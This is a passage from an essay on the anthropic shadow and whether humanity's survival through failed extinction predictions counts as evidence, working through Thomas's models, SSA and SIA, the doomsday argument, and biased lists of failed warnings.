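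Human causes also change over time. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed a constant rate of disaster, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues needed the rate to have stayed level or fallen. To show how large a modern risk might be, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that single year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the annual risk from all natural causes.

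P also describes only the volcano, whereas the chance that an extinction prediction comes true depends both on how often humanity is in mortal danger and on how well forecasters can tell. Someone who conditions on survival cannot use the record to distinguish poor forecasters in a safe world from good ones in a dangerous world that happened to survive. But good forecasters would have been warning of real dangers, and other evidence can often settle whether a danger was real. If a preacher expected a comet to destroy the Earth, for example, astronomers can calculate how close it came.

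The anthropic shadow hides very little of the record on AI, because until recently no AI system could have caused a catastrophe. Humanity's survival through two thousand years of prophecies therefore involved no luck with AI. The selection effect matters to a forecast about AI only when someone judges that forecast by the fate of older predictions.

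## The case that survival is evidence

Thomas accepts that nobody on Earth could have found signs in the rocks of a past catastrophe that ended life, but he denies that this matters. On the usual view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and the fact that they could not easily have had other evidence makes no difference in itself. We know that no catastrophe has ended life on Earth, which is a reason to think such catastrophes are rare. He concludes that "the existence of the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". He defends this with a model close to the 2010 one, but with many chances for an eruption instead of one.

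### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

In the model, one person lives on Earth in each generation until extinction. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. The rocks show that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far, and life survived all of those eruptions.

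Ćirković and colleagues seem to think f will fall well short of the true P, so Jack should adjust f upwards. Thomas thinks that if the history is long enough, Jack should be confident that P is close to f. He argues by starting with a case nobody disputes and changing one feature at a time until it becomes Jack's.

The undisputed case is a coin. Jacob is bored at home and flips his favourite coin n times to learn how often it lands heads. If the true chance of heads is p, the probability that he gets heads in a fraction f of the flips is

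(number of ways to arrange the heads) × p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn)

This is highest when p equals f, and it falls off more steeply the more often he flips. Suppose he gets 40% heads. After 20 flips, that result is about two thirds as probable with a fair coin as with a coin that has a 40% chance of heads. After 400 flips, it is only about one three-thousandth as probable. If Jacob ruled out no value of p at the start, enough flips will convince him that p is close to f.

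Jacob now has a dog, Gemma, who is normally calm but gets excited by portraits. Each time she sees the head on the coin, she barks with known probability 1 − q. She stays quiet throughout. If there were ten heads and q is 0.9, the chance of her staying quiet was 0.9^10, or about 35%, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. In general the chance is q^(fn), which does not depend on p. Once Jacob has counted the heads, Gemma's silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one between any two hypotheses about the coin, and his estimate stays at f.

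Gemma's silence corresponds to the absence of a fatal eruption, but a bark would not have reduced the number of people in the world. So Thomas moves the example to Mars, where a parallel series of people live with no risk of extinction. Jack's contemporary there, Jill, learns everything about Earth's history. The number of people who ever live now depends on the eruptions, but Thomas thinks Jill can ignore this, just as Jacob would. If she knew the chance of an eruption was p, she would assign probability p to an eruption before any given generation, and the rest of her calculation is the same as Jacob's.

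Thomas expects some readers to resist this step. Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is and knows only that he is somebody. He has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in a world of 10 people, and a 1 in 100 chance in a world of 100. Learning that he is Jacob therefore favours the smaller world by a factor of ten. If the coin affects how many people exist, Jacob can match his belief in heads to the known chance either before or after he learns who he is, but not both. Thomas keeps the match for the ordinary case, in which people know who they are, and for the amnesiac he is content to "let the chips fall where they may". He thinks it would be odd if nobody could estimate a coin's bias without first working out how each flip affects the size of the population. That seems reasonable, but it is a choice, and other theories of how to reason about one's own existence differ on it.

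The remaining difference is that Jill could have looked across at a dead Earth and Jack could not. To see whether this matters, Thomas gives them the same information. Both know how eruptions work, what Q is, the full history of the two planets, and that Jack and Jill exist, and each knows that he or she is one of the two. They differ only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. This could affect the estimate only if being Jack were more probable under some values of P than under others. But given everything they share, each is equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever P is.

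Suppose Jack and Jill compare notes by radio. Jill says that fatal eruptions must be rare, because Earth still has people on it after so many generations. Jack knows every fact she used and can't fault her reasoning. To keep the anthropic shadow, he would have to say that his own existence is evidence for her but not for him. He might object that he knew in advance there had been no fatal eruptions. Thomas answers that Jack didn't know this in advance, because he inferred it from the fact that Earth has a late generation with him in it, and before he knew who he was, he might have been Jill.

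### The tile and the assassin

Toby Crisford had made much the same argument two years earlier. Crisford was the commenter who raised the coin and the blue tile under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. The tile does the same work as Gemma, since it may turn red only when the coin lands heads. Crisford also drew the structure as a chain:

P → eruptions → our existence

P affects whether we exist only through the eruptions that happen, so anyone who already knows how many there were learns nothing more about P from the fact that we exist.

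Besides pointing out that nobody can observe being dead, the blogger imagined an assassin who kills everyone about to get more heads than average, and who tells people so. Anyone who finished the experiment alive would know that their count was too low. Crisford answered that the same is true of people with a blue tile, who should still trust their count.

Both were right about their own example, because the examples differ in a way neither mentioned. In a large group the average share of heads will be very close to the coin's true chance, so the assassin in effect compares each person's count with the true chance. A person who gets 40 heads in 100 flips and lives has learned that the true chance is at least 40%, and should raise the estimate to about 44%. If the assassin had instead killed everyone with more than 50 heads, whatever the coin's true chance, a survivor with 40 heads would have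 learned nothing extra and should have kept the estimate at 40%. A volcano is like this second assassin, because it kills according to the eruptions that occur, regardless of their true rate.

### Why 5.5 is the wrong correction

Ćirković and colleagues were right that survivors see too few eruptions. Suppose somebody tells Jack that the true chance is p before he has looked at the rocks. Knowing that no eruption was fatal, he should expect to find eruptions before only a fraction p₀ of the generations, where

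p₀ = pq ÷ (1 − p + pq)

This is the formula from the 2010 paper, whose 5.5 is p divided by p₀ when p is 1/2 and p₀ is 1/11.

But nobody has told Jack the true chance. He has the observed frequency, f, and wants to work back to P. He could ask which value of P would make f the most likely thing for a survivor to find, and solving the formula for p gives

f₀ = f ÷ (q + (1 − q)f)

If f is 1/11 and q is 1/10, then f₀ is 1/2. Survivors would expect to find eruptions before one generation in eleven if the true chance were a half, but finding that frequency does not by itself show that the chance is a half.

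That conclusion leaves out what Jack learned from the fact that no eruption was fatal. To see how much it leaves out, suppose there have been 22 generations and two eruptions, q is 1/10, and Jack is choosing between a P of 1/11 and a P of 1/2.

| What Jack learns | Chance if P is 1/11 | Chance if P is 1/2 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 22 generations | 15% | 0.0002% | favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1 |
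| Two eruptions, given that none was fatal | 1.9% | 28% | favours 1/2 by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.28% | 0.00006% | favours 1/11 by about 5,150 to 1 |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, two eruptions in 22 generations are evidence for the higher value, but the first row is much stronger evidence for the lower one. Together they give odds of 5,150 to 1, exactly what Jacob would get from two heads in 22 flips of an ordinary coin. If Jack learns about the eruptions first, his odds become 5,150 to 1 at that point. They do not change when he learns that neither eruption was fatal, because two eruptions have a 1% chance of sparing everyone whatever P is.

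Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging by the latest evidence and forgetting how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. In his example, a patient named Jones tests negative on a test that misses a disease less than 1% of the time. The result is strong evidence that Jones is healthy, but if the doctors had very good reason to think Jones was ill, they may still think so. Suppose that 9,990 out of 10,000 patients like Jones have the disease. About 100 of the ill patients and all 10 healthy ones will test negative, so about ten out of eleven people with a negative result are ill. Similarly, before Jack counts the eruptions, he should already be confident that P is very low. The count then raises his estimate, but only as far as f.

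A longer history doesn't help the case for the shadow. It makes the frequency stronger evidence for f₀, but it also strengthens the evidence from survival, and the estimate settles more firmly on f.

### The three earlier papers

Thomas finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues meant when they wrote that the actual probability of an eruption is 5.5 times the first estimate. They may have been comparing the probability with the frequency a survivor should expect, and that comparison is correct. But it would be wrong to multiply an observed frequency by 5.5. The second model in their paper already gave the answer Thomas defends.

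His complaint about Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concerns the time humans needed before they could study their own past. In the extreme case, where that time is fixed and only just over, they treated the waiting period as given, and 200,000 years of survival became uninformative. Thomas has two objections. They took it as background that humans lasted long enough to become observers, although that is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. They also left out part of what we know, which is that humans became observers *before* now and have lasted *until* now. If μ is the annual rate of extinction and t is humanity's present age, the likelihood of all this is

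(chance of becoming observers by t, given survival to t) × e^(−μt)

The first factor doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare rates. This leaves the calculation Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made before applying any correction.

This holds even if no species could study its past in under 200,000 years. We would then be certain to find a long history behind us, but we would have learned that from geology and biology. Even so, only about one species in a million would survive that long at an annual risk of 1 in 14,000. If Thomas is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues didn't need to argue that a fixed waiting time is implausible, and the small loosening of their bounds was also unnecessary.

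Tegmark and Bostrom went furthest to avoid using our survival as evidence, and instead used the Earth's late formation to derive a lower bound of 2.5 billion years on the average time between vacuum decays. Thomas points out that we also know no vacuum decay has happened here in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If the average gap is τ billion years, the chance of that is e^(−13.7/τ), which is below 5% when τ is less than about 4.5. This simpler calculation, which Tegmark and Bostrom had rejected, gives a tighter bound than theirs. If the times of formation, evolution and decay are independent, as they assume, the date of the Earth's formation adds nothing to it.

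### When a filter destroys evidence

Bostrom's fishing net is the usual illustration of the anthropic shadow, and it seems to count against Thomas. He agrees that the catch is no evidence about fish too small for the net to hold, but he thinks the example depends on details that people assume without noticing.

His angler, Sarah, has a net with big holes and has caught only big fish. The net could not have caught small fish, so once she knows the size of the holes, the catch adds no evidence about whether the pond has any. If the size of the holes is also unrelated to what lives in the pond, she has no evidence about small fish at all. Suppose instead Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The big holes are then excellent evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. If she doesn't know how big the holes are,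 catching only big fish is also some evidence that the pond has no small ones.

He does the same with survivorship bias, the category in which Toby Ord had placed the anthropic shadow in *The Precipice* (2020). David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. This is no evidence about the diet, because David went looking for centenarians and would have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached a hundred, he would have had good evidence that the diet was healthy. In both cases all ten have gone a hundred years without a fatal heart attack, but in the first David's search guaranteed that result, while in the second it depended on their health.

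Passing through a filter is not evidence when it was equally likely on every hypothesis. For Jack, passing means that Earth still has people on it in his generation, and how likely that was depends heavily on P. Neither version of David's study matches Jack's position exactly, so Thomas uses the analogy only to show that the familiar examples cannot settle the matter on their own.

### The firing squad

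Philosophers were already arguing about whether survivors learn anything from surviving. They keep returning to a case that John Leslie described in 1989. In Kotzen's version, a prisoner faces a firing squad, knowing that the shooters will either miss on purpose or fire at random in his general direction. After the shots, he finds that he is alive. Most people think this is evidence that the shooters meant to miss. If random fire would spare him one time in twenty, his survival favours a deliberate miss by 20 to 1.

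Elliott Sober disagreed, defending the objection that nobody could have observed constants of physics unsuited to life. He argued that any likelihood has to allow for how the observation came about. Given that the prisoner is there to observe anything, he is certain to observe that he is alive, whatever the shooters intended. Both likelihoods are 1, so he learns nothing about their intentions. People who condition on humanity's survival make the same calculation.

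Jonathan Weisberg replied in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that this view forces Sober to reject plainly correct inferences. He blamed confusion about what the prisoner should treat as background knowledge. As Kotzen reports Weisberg's account, that background should include only conditional statements about what the prisoner could not have observed, such as that if the bullets had hit him, he would now be observing nothing. This is equally true whether or not the shooters meant to miss, so the 20 to 1 ratio is unchanged.

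Kotzen doubts that anyone can draw this line in a principled way while keeping Sober's general approach. Information about how an observation came about includes the size of the holes in the net, but it also seems to include the fact that the net caught a large fish. If we add that outcome to the background information, every observation becomes certain under every hypothesis, so no observation can be evidence for any of them. "I am alive to look" is more like the large fish than the holes, because it describes an outcome.

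Kotzen argues that your existence can be evidence even if, unlike the prisoner, you did not exist before the danger. This matters here because most of the dates on a list of failed predictions passed before anyone now alive existed. Suppose you learn that, just after fertilisation, doctors put the egg that became you in a petri dish, and then either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. Your existence is evidence that they were careful, even though you did not yet exist when they handled the egg. Kotzen adds that on the opposing view your existence can be evidence for other people but never for you, the same split as between Jack and Jill, and he counts this against the view.

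Sober later allowed, in 2009, that a different version of the argument from physics might escape his objection. If the physical constants could have changed from moment to moment under chance, then design arguably makes what we observe more probable than chance does. Extinction is more like this version than like the one with fixed constants, because each predicted date was another time when humanity could have ended.

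A defender of the shadow can still say that intuitions about firing squads are weak evidence. Crisford met this reply in the comments on a later post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), which used a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and lives. Crisford thought it obvious that the player had probably picked the safer gun. Jonas Moss thought it equally obvious that the player had learned nothing, and added that nobody should trust intuition about probability anyway.

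Crisford then asked what happens if the player has to play again. A player who has learned nothing from surviving should not care whether to keep the gun or switch, and might switch for a trivial reward. Over two rounds, a player who keeps the same gun survives about half the time, depending almost entirely on the first pick. A player who switches has to fire the dangerous gun once, and survives about one time in 1,000. Moss was persuaded, saying that it looked incoherent to take survival for granted when estimating the odds but not when acting on them, although he remained uncomfortable "pretending we could have observed non-existence". This is the best argument in the dispute, because it shows that people who discard the evidence of their own survival make worse choices and die more often, without requiring agreement about what a probability is or what a survivor ought to feel.

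### Reading the list from Mars

An extinction prediction that comes true leaves no survivors, so Q is 0 for the tally. Thomas considers this extreme case for volcanoes, where Jack can be sure before he opens a geology book that there have been no eruptions. Jack should still be confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of zero will probably be too low, but only because a chance can't be below zero. The same is true of estimating a coin's chance of heads as zero after it lands tails 1,000 times in a row.

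The same goes for the list of predictions. Anyone who knows that people are still here after fifty predicted dates can tell without reading the entries that every prediction failed. The survivorship objection is right that the failures add no further evidence, but it overlooks the survival itself, which was far from certain if the predictions were any good. That survival is plainly informative to Jill, who is reading the same list on Mars and could have found that it stopped at the twelfth entry because everyone on Earth had died.

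A count of imaginary planets shows what she would learn. It starts with 1,000 planets for each of the three values of p in the earlier calculation, and people on every planet make fifty independent extinction predictions. After the fiftieth date, there are still people on 951 of the planets where p is 0.1%, 605 of those where it is 1%, and 5 of those where it is 10%. Everyone on these 1,561 planets has a list of fifty failed predictions. About 61% of them live where p is 0.1%, 39% where it is 1%, and 0.3% where it is 10%. The calculation that ignored the selection effect gave the same percentages.

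Readers who condition on survival give the fifty-first prediction a 3.7% chance of coming true, so they expect to lose about 58 of the 1,561 planets. Readers who count their survival as evidence give it a 0.5% chance, which matches the seven or eight planets that would actually be lost.

Jill would still have the ordinary reasons to give the list less weight, and those reasons apply on both planets. For example, the prophets may have copied one another, or the danger may be new to Earth.

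The count of planets relies on the assumption that the universe contains planets of all three kinds. Suppose instead that it contains a huge number of inhabited planets, all with the same p. However large p is, some planet will survive all fifty dates, and its people will have a list like ours. Moss had made a similar suggestion, comparing us with somebody who is shown worlds one after another until a suitable one turns up, which is the same as David going out to look for centenarians. Crisford thought this a poor comparison if there is only one world, but conceded that the shadow might return if there are very many.

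Even then, Crisford found, it returns in full only for people who regard themselves as randomly chosen from the observers at the same point in their planets' histories. It isn't clear what "the same point" would mean for us. It could be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first people could talk.

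## How assumptions about one's own existence change the answer

Whether the anthropic shadow returns in a universe with many planets depends on which reference class we use. In anthropic reasoning, a reference class is the set of observers one might have been, whereas forecasters use the term for a set of past cases. The two best-known rules for reasoning from one's own existence are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Thomas has proposed a third approach that makes reference classes largely unnecessary.

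### Three rules

Suppose a fair coin decides how many people will ever exist. Heads means 10 people and tails means 100, and each lives in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms and can't see its number.

Under SSA, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the actual observers in your reference class. Somebody would be in a room whether the coin landed heads or tails, so your probability for heads stays at 1/2. Once you see that your room is number 7, you should favour the smaller world, heads, by 10 to 1, like Jacob when he learned which person he was.

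Under SIA, you count your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see the number, you favour tails by 10 to 1. Seeing the number 7 favours heads by the same factor, so you end up with a probability of 1/2 for each.

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, reasons in the other direction. As with Jacob, he matches beliefs to the known chances once people know who they are, so your probability for heads should be 1/2 after you see the number. This implies that you should have favoured tails by 10 to 1 beforehand, but his argument does not depend on that earlier belief.

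Scott Alexander asked whether Thomas was applying SIA to the anthropic shadow without using the term. The two approaches give the same numbers wherever the chances are known, and Thomas derives a version of SIA from his principle. But he doesn't start from the claim that existing is evidence. If someone is certain that they exist before considering any evidence, their existence can't be evidence for them. He makes no firm claim about questions where chances don't seem to apply, such as a choice between scientific theories. He also accepts the awkward result that, in a universe big enough to contain exact duplicates of you and your surroundings, you should favour hypotheses on which there are more duplicates.

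### The two-century example

Imagine a planet where 100 people live in each century. Someone predicts that everyone will die at the end of the first. A fair coin decided which of two hypotheses, Low or High, is true. The prediction has a 10% chance of coming true under Low and a 90% chance under High. You live in the second century, so you know that the prediction failed.

That failure has a probability of 0.9 on Low and 0.1 on High, so plain updating favours Low by 9 to 1. SIA uses the expected number of people in your position, which is 90 on Low and 10 on High, and gives the same odds. So does Thomas's principle.

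Suppose SSA's reference class is everyone who ever lives on this single planet. If the planet survives the deadline, it has 200 people in total, half of them in the second century. The chance that a random person lives in the second century is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 on Low and 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 on High, so the ratio is again 9 to 1.

The odds stay at 1 to 1 only if the reference class is limited to people living after the deadline. All of them live on a planet that survived, so your being on one is no evidence for either hypothesis. This is the full selection effect that the survivorship objection requires. If there is only one planet, keeping the odds at 1 to 1 also requires assuming that somebody was certain to be alive after the deadline on either hypothesis. Otherwise, High gives a 90% chance that nobody is in the class, and SSA in its usual form excludes possible histories without observers.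 The remaining histories favour Low by 9 to 1.

Now add a second prediction, due at the end of the second century with the same chance of coming true, and a third century if it fails. You still live in the second. SIA gives 9 to 1 as before, because the later prediction doesn't change the expected number of people in your position. Under SSA it matters how many people come after you. If the second prediction comes true, second-century people are half of everyone, and if it fails they are a third:

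Low: 0.9 × (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.315

High: 0.1 × (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3) ≈ 0.048

The ratio is about 6.5 to 1. Low makes a third century likely, and a long history makes a random person less likely to live as early as the second century.

SSA also changes the answer if there are very many such planets, all Low or all High, with only the first prediction. For every 100 planets on Low, about 10,000 people live in the first century and 9,000 in the second, so second-century people are 47% of the total. On High, second-century people are 1,000 out of 11,000, or 9%. The ratio is about 5.2 to 1 in favour of Low. Killing most planets no longer counts as heavily against High, because the early deaths also shrink the total population from which SSA treats you as randomly drawn.

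| Case | SIA | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, only second-century people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet, one prediction | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1, or 1 to 1 if somebody was certain to be there |
| One planet, two predictions | 9 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 9 to 1, or 1 to 1 if somebody was certain to be there |
| Many planets, one prediction | 9 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The difference between 9 and 5.2 disappears if the universe contains both Low and High planets, or if the reference class includes a huge population elsewhere whose size doesn't depend on these predictions. In either case, the total number of people is nearly the same whichever hypothesis is true of your planet.

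### The doomsday argument

The shifts from 9 to 6.5 and from 9 to 5.2 are mild cases of the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of births to predict how long humanity will last. In Thomas's example, humanity has a 1/2 chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance of lasting until there have been 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under SSA, that rank is a million times more probable if humanity dies out early, so you should be almost certain that it will. Under SIA, you started out favoring the larger population by a million to one, which cancels the effect of learning your rank. Thomas keeps the probability at 1/2 because that is the known chance and you know your rank.

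In the two-century example, the doomsday argument also raises the probability that the next prediction comes true. Under SIA, somebody in the second century should give the second prediction an 18% chance of coming true. Under SSA, they should give it about 25%, partly because High is more probable and partly because SSA directly favours short histories.

The same calculation works for the fifty failed predictions and the three possible chances of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Suppose there are many planets where the same number of people live between one deadline and the next, and predictions continue for as long as anyone is alive. The share of all people who live just after the fiftieth deadline is p × (1 − p)^50, which is 0.095%, 0.61% and 0.052% for the three values. Starting from equal beliefs, SSA therefore gives them probabilities of about 13%, 80% and 7%. The next prediction then has about a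 1.5% chance of coming true, compared with 0.5% under plain updating and 3.7% for someone who conditions on survival. SSA's estimate is about three times that of plain updating, even though the fifty failures are still strong evidence against the 10% hypothesis under SSA.

Philosophers and physicists still disagree about whether the doomsday shift is real. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept it. They multiply the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you are that person, out of everyone in the reference class. If you are the k-th human and N humans ever live, the first probability is the same for every N of at least k, and the second is 1/N. They regard the 1/N factor as a modest penalty on futures with very many people, which good evidence could easily outweigh.

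Their main objection is to rules that leave out the second step. A prisoner who knows only that she exists might start by thinking that the chance of life on a suitable planet could be any order of magnitude. A rule that uses only the probability of her existence, which here behaves like SIA, would make her 99.9% sure, with no other evidence, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem, after an imagined thinker who keeps betting on the theory with more observers while experiments go against it.

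*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends SIA by arguing that every other view must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*, had already examined some of these, including apparent psychic powers. To see how such powers could arise, suppose the first two humans agree to have children unless a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, and that if they do, their descendants will bring the total number of humans to two billion. SSA treats them as random samples from everyone who ever lives, so they are certain to be among the first two people if they have no children, but have only a one-in-a-billion chance of it otherwise. They should therefore expect ten heads, at odds of about a million to one in favor. Few people would believe this. Thomas's view avoids the conclusion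 because the couple know who they are and so should go by the chance of 1 in 1,024.

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) argues that even SIA can't remove the doomsday shift if there are many civilisations of unknown size. He represents each civilisation by an urn of balls numbered in order of birth, pours all the urns together and draws one ball. In his example, there are 20 balls and he draws number 3. If one way of filling the urns includes five times as many 3s as another, the draw favours it by 5 to 1. If a few giant urns held most of the balls, there would be very few low numbers, so drawing a low number favours small urns. The total number of balls cancels out of his formula, which removes SIA's preference for more observers. He estimates the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century.

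The total population cancels because Simpson lets it vary independently of how large civilisations tend to grow. For a given total, universes where civilisations die young therefore contain more civilisations. In the two-century example, if we give High 1.73 times as many planets so that both hypotheses have equal populations, SIA also yields 5.2 to 1. It is hard to see why there should be more planets just because the people on them die sooner.

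### Does SSA bring the shadow back?

People on internet forums have argued at length about whether SSA supports the anthropic shadow. One contributor expected that it would, but changed their mind after working through an example based on the Cold War. In the example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, a billion live after it. If there is only one planet, then under both SSA and SIA a person living afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1.

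Another participant replied that the shadow reappears if there are many planets with the same level of risk, each with its own cold war. People living after the war are then 1 in 101 of all people if the risk is 99%, and 90 in 190 if it is 10%, so living after the war favours the lower risk by about 48 to 1. The participant added that survival would give no information if the reference class included only people living after the invention of nuclear weapons. The first contributor thought this class an odd choice, partly because anyone who used it would treat a second or third cold war differently from the one they had already survived.

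A similar exchange followed Thomas's paper on the anthropic shadow. One reader suggested keeping that name for any remaining difference between SSA and SIA. Another answered that Ćirković and colleagues had made a stronger claim, that a long record without extinction should reassure us less about extinction than a long dry spell reassures us about rain.

The stronger claim fails under SSA with an inclusive class, as the two-century example shows. With many planets, somebody in the first century already favours High by 1.7 to 1, before any deadline has passed, because High makes the total population smaller. Survival into the second century then multiplies the odds of Low by nine, exactly as plain updating would, giving 5.2 to 1 in favour of Low. Survival keeps its full weight as evidence, and the answer is gloomier than under plain updating only because of the initial doomsday shift towards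 High. Crisford reached much the same view in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, describing the result as the naive estimate plus the doomsday argument.

Another forum argument is about decisions. Suppose that people killed in a catastrophe continue as ghosts who feel nothing and can do nothing. The best choices stay the same, because nothing that anyone cares about has changed. But if the ghosts count as observers, the number of observers no longer depends on the catastrophe, and the selection effect disappears. A critic asked how being such a ghost differed from being dead. The poster replied that it made no difference to the value of any choice, which was why the point at which observers stop existing should not affect how anyone reasons.

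The best case for the anthropic shadow in these discussions came from a fantasy story. A world at war with a destructive force summons a hero from elsewhere before each battle, and it has won all 1,079 so far. If many worlds do this, some will have won that often by luck, and only surviving worlds can summon anybody. The hero should therefore treat the victories as weak evidence that the world will keep winning, although a native who lived through them all should treat them as strong evidence.

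People are born wherever their ancestors survived, so safer planets have more people reading lists of failed prophecies. These readers would be in the hero's position if something had instead chosen planets that were still inhabited and put one reader on each.

### Anthropic fragility

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, accepts that SIA rules out an extreme shadow but defends a weaker one. He thinks the Earth may be overdue for a disaster, like an overinflated balloon that has not burst yet, and that we could set it off by accident. He calls this anthropic fragility.

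Turchin's toy example is a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core, which has an even chance of exploding in any 100 million years and would sterilise the planet. The Earth has survived for 4.5 billion years, or 45 such periods, which had a chance of about 1 in 35 trillion. People on a planet this lucky would still have a 50% chance of surviving another 100 million years, so the danger is that a small disturbance, such as a probe that melts its way down to the core, might set off the explosion. The same could be true of the climate. He suggests that the threshold for runaway warming might lie a few degrees above present temperatures instead of tens of degrees, but he reaches this figure by dividing the usual range by ten and gives no physical argument for that number.

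He gives several reasons why SIA might not cancel the shadow. One is that dangerous planets could outnumber safe ones. Suppose life had a 1% chance of lasting on each of 10,000 planets, and 10 other planets were completely safe. About 100 of the dangerous planets would still have people on them, compared with all 10 of the safe ones. Most observers would then live on dangerous planets that had been lucky, and they would underestimate their danger if they took their own past as typical.

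The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that survival is weak evidence. The odds favoured dangerous planets by 1,000 to 1 before accounting for survival and by 10 to 1 afterwards, so survival shifted the odds by a factor of 100 towards safety, as Bayes' rule requires. The danger stays high in this example because of the starting belief that safe planets are rare, and that belief needs support from geology or astronomy.

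Turchin also rejects the argument by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that early observers would have noticed a short past. He limits the reference class to people who can understand the anthropic shadow, and dates them from about the 1970s. This choice leads to a doomsday argument, since a class only fifty years old may not last much longer. He makes an exception for nuclear war, where he thinks the decades since the 1970s do count as evidence.

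A critic objected that surviving by luck doesn't necessarily leave the survivor fragile. A tank that has come through a dozen battles because every shell missed is as sound as any other tank, whereas a plane full of holes may break up on landing. Turchin agreed that it depends on the mechanism of the catastrophe. Humans couldn't cause a gamma-ray burst but might trigger a supervolcano. This leaves the ordinary warning that the past is a poor guide to the effects of new human actions, and that warning doesn't depend on any theory of one's own existence.

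### The price of the full effect

A defender can keep the odds at 1 to 1 by insisting that our existence was certain on every hypothesis. But anyone who believes this makes worse choices at Russian roulette and has to give up a popular explanation of why the Earth suits life so well. According to that explanation, most planets don't suit life, but there are so many that some were bound to. Crisford points out that if our existence was never in doubt, the Earth's suitability for life is no evidence that there are many planets.

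The alternative is the combination Crisford identified of a great many inhabited planets and a reference class of people at the same point in history. He notes that Bostrom distrusts anthropic arguments that depend on a special choice of class, and rejects the doomsday argument for that reason. The anthropic shadow does worse than the doomsday argument by that standard, because its class is even harder to define. Brewer and colleagues think that the choice of class makes no difference as long as the class is at least as broad as the question, and that a narrower class gives wrong results. Since the question is how often planets get past a deadline, the class has to include people who lived before it.

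The narrow class also has to change each time a deadline passes, and this can cost its users money. Take a long-lived woman in the first century of the two-century example, on one of many planets. Before the deadline her class is the people of her own time, so she thinks Low and High are equally likely, but that Low would be 90% probable if her planet survived. She therefore pays £80 for a ticket worth £100 if Low is true, with her money back if the planet dies. Her planet survives the deadline, and her class becomes the people of the second century. She now thinks Low is 50% probable, so she sells the ticket for £60. She has lost £20 whichever hypothesis is true. Someone using SIA would have valued the ticket at £90 both times, and someone using SSA with everyone in the class at about £84 both times.

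## How lists lose the warnings that came true

Popular lists of failed warnings contain only failures because their compilers set out to collect failures, so observer selection is not needed to explain the pattern. These lists also mix predictions of the end of the world with much smaller fears, such as that trains would drive passengers mad or that a sweetener would give people cancer. When one of these smaller fears comes true, plenty of people survive to record it, but it is still left off the lists for ordinary reasons. Compilers prefer embarrassing mistakes, people remember a correct warning as part of the story of the disaster, and a warning that makes people act can look foolish once the danger has passed.

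### Collecting mistakes

Many of the examples come from Pessimists Archive, a project by the writer Louis Anslow. It gathers old newspaper clippings about alarms that now seem silly, and articles on the campaign against artificial ice, the fuss over the Sony Walkman and a century of predictions that robots would take all the jobs. Anslow says he aims to educate people about "technophobia and moral panics", and the organisations that support the project say they do so to defend technological progress.

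People who doubt that AI is dangerous often cite Pessimists Archive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cited it in a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, as evidence that every important new technology has set off a moral panic. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whose endorsement appears on the site, wondered whether today's warnings of extinction would one day be listed there too. The site's newsletter article *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) already likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, to Paul Ehrlich, who predicted famines that did not happen.

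Even an honest list of groundless panics can't show what share of all warnings were groundless. Someone who looks for fifty groundless panics will find them whether they make up nine warnings in ten or one in ten, so the list is about equally likely in either case. It does show that educated people sometimes panic over nothing, but nobody disputes that.

Correct warnings are recorded in different books from failed ones. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covered asbestos and BSE, or mad cow disease, in its first volume in 2001, and lead in petrol in its 2013 volume. Most readers think of these as public health disasters and rarely as correct predictions. Scott Alexander's examples of fulfilled warnings also come mostly from history books. The agency's volumes have the opposite bias from Anslow's clippings. In every case in the 2001 volume, people had ignored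 an early warning of real harm, so a reader who knew nothing else would conclude that such warnings are nearly always right.

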